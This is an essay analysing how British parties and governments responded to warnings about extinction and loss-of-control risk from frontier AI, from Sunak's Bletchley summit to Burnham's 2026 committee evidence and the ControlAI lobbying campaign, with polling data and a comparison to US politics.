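In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak quoted the one-sentence warning about extinction that scientists and company heads had signed that May. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate. Like the American senators who ordered a study of catastrophic risks in 2022, he was willing to pay for research but not to impose rules.

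The following week he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction, and it was not binding. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, which companies supplied voluntarily.

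Labour, then in opposition, wanted to go further. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The two largest parties therefore went into that year's election agreeing that the danger deserved a government's attention, but disagreeing about whether to impose binding rules on companies.

### Labour's missing bill

Labour won, and in July 2024 the new government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models but announced no specific bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. At the Paris summit that month, where JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety", Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final statement. Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Sunak's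 AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech.

By December 2025, ministers were saying that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI* noted that the manifesto promise had still not produced a bill.

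An American president can blame Congress for inaction, but a British government with a large majority can usually get its bills through the House of Commons. Labour had a very large majority, so the delay was mostly the government's choice. Labour changed its approach to AI while still saying the same things about the danger, and without a quarrel between left and right.

### The ControlAI campaign

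ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, tried to hold Labour to its promise by asking members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures to sign a short text. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation".

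Signatories therefore report other people's fear of extinction without having to say they share it. Labour MPs could also easily accept the request, because it came from their own party's manifesto. The signatures are good evidence that politicians did not mind their names appearing beside the extinction claim, but weaker evidence that they believed it.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, describes how the group collected them. About three staff members, who had no contacts in Parliament when they began in late 2024, wrote to politicians they had never met and offered to brief them. They held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which produced only about five to ten signatures.

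Two members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the post that gives these figures, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The success rate covers only people who had agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the email.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That suggests around 46 MPs, or about 7% of the Commons. For comparison, lgonza records that 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion for Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which Parliament passed in 2008.

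lgonza does not break the total down by party, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether support was evenly spread. The supporters whom ControlAI named do come from several parties:

| Party | Some of the named supporters |
|---|---|
| Labour | Anneliese Dodds; Lord Browne, a former defence secretary |
| Conservative | Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister; Sir John Whittingdale |
| Liberal Democrat | Lord Clement-Jones |
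| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | Ben Lake |
| None | Baroness Kidron |

Lord Browne and Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, were among the campaign's leaders, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The campaign urged Keir Starmer, then the Labour prime minister, to resist American pressure against regulation.

No law followed. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened severe, large-scale harm. The Commons had not considered it by early May, and the bill had not become law by the end of November.

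ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, who can sign a statement but cannot make policy. The companies had better access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Ministers are supposed to meet the companies they may regulate, and the count doesn't prove that these meetings delayed the bill. It does suggest that ministers heard the industry's arguments most often.

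### From the hoax posts to the "tipping point"

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, asking him to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* reported that the government was still exploring other interventions.

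The Labour government rejected the proposed remedy but did not ridicule the warnings. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026) reported that, in the week Trump called the warnings a hoax, the British minister Louise Haigh was preparing a speech urging governments to listen to the experts.

Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain about this. It also found that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace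 human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham could also point to an attack the week before on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He thought AI tools had probably helped the hackers, and said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack gave him an example of a danger that voters could understand, as the Hugging Face attack had done for American politicians, but an attack by people using AI is not evidence that AI will escape control.

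Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement, which he hoped to call the Manchester Compact:

- People must be able to control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

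He said the experts might work inside the companies, which is close to what Dario Amodei had proposed in September. He credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called "a global asset", and borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump.

Burnham did not mention extinction in this part of his evidence. Two days later, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about it, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

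Burnham's policy was much milder than his language. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them independent testing, but does not promise a law on frontier AI. The government's cyber security bill makes essential services improve their defences against hackers, but does not limit what anyone may build. Trump also relied on voluntary tests and an unenforceable promise from AI executives. The two leaders disagreed completely in public about whether people might lose control of AI, but both let the companies decide how much to cooperate. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning Burnham, illustrated one weakness of this approach by pointing out that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

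All these statements came from Labour ministers or from backbenchers and peers, so they do not show what the leaders of the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, Reform UK or the Greens thought. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, is the most interesting case because it has the closest ties to Trump. On 4 December, when the dividing lines in Congress were already clear, PoliticsHome published an article headed *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

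### What British voters thought

Britons were becoming warier of AI. The share who thought it had more risks than benefits rose slightly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, which used a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults. In September, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in concern.

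Party differences depended on the question asked. More in Common's *Politics Technology* found that Conservative and Reform voters were especially likely to say that technology was changing too fast. In the United States, Democrats more often said that AI was developing too fast. But Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey by the pollster Mandate in which progressive voters in both countries were more likely than others to call AI's effects on society harmful. More in Common's finding was about technology in general and Mandate's was about harm already happening, so neither measures belief in extinction.

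Diffusion's *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 adults and held five focus groups. It found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and that voters who had left Labour were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. Those voters had gone both to the Greens on Labour's left and to Reform on its right, so the worry did not follow the usual left-right divide. Only one of the messages tested, that regulation would rein in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform voters. In the US, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had found common ground on much the same subject.

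Reform's supporters could still be receptive to a claim that scientists had invented the danger. *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that only 32% of them felt scientists were on their side, the lowest share for any party. Not everyone expected the lack of political conflict to last. In October the polling company Focaldata wrote a guest post for the newsletter Comment is Freed titled *AI as the next political divide* (Freedman, 2026).

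### How good a test Britain is

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First leader to act on frontier AI | Joe Biden, a Democrat | Rishi Sunak, a Conservative |
| What the other party did in office | Revoked Biden's order; renamed the safety institute | Kept Sunak's institute; renamed it |
| Head of government in autumn 2026 | Called loss of control a hoax | Warned of a "dangerous tipping point" |
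| National law requiring safety tests of frontier AI | None | None |

The warnings were almost identical in the two countries, so they cannot by themselves explain why American politicians divided over them and British politicians, as far as the evidence shows, did not. How leaders responded is a better explanation, and it probably mattered which party acted first. Trump could campaign against a Democrat's executive order, but a British Conservative who called the danger invented would be attacking the work of a Conservative prime minister.

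British politicians also had sceptical arguments available to them. Philip Ball argued in Prospect magazine that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on the public (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*). He complained that journalists treated the people building AI as the only experts on it. He was not alleging a hoax, because he thought the industry had come to believe its own myth. A party leader could easily have turned his argument into a claim that the risk was a hoax, but no British prime minister did.

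But a country's stake in AI limits its leaders' choices. Trump had tied his economic record to investment in AI, and American companies were leading the field. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters but a much smaller industry, so a slowdown would hurt a British prime minister less. The argument about racing China is also weaker in a country that isn't leading, although Morgan McSweeney, a former Downing Street chief of staff, made a version of it in 2026 when he said that AI was a matter of "democrats against authoritarians" (City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*). If Burnham governed the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, he might sound more like Trump, or at least more like Gavin Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

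Britain's party system also differs from that of the US. In YouGov's *Voting intention, 20-21 September 2026* (2026), five British parties had between 12% and 23% support. A British party leader therefore speaks to less than a quarter of voters, while a US party leader speaks to nearly half, and British voters who dislike one party have several others to choose from. This should make the country slower to split into two camps. But a small party also has a reason to take an unusual position to get noticed, so one leader could still start a quarrel.

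Agreeing has so far required little of British parties, as was true of American parties in 2022. Labour has not yet published a bill that would cost an AI company money, so Conservative and Reform MPs have not had to vote on one.
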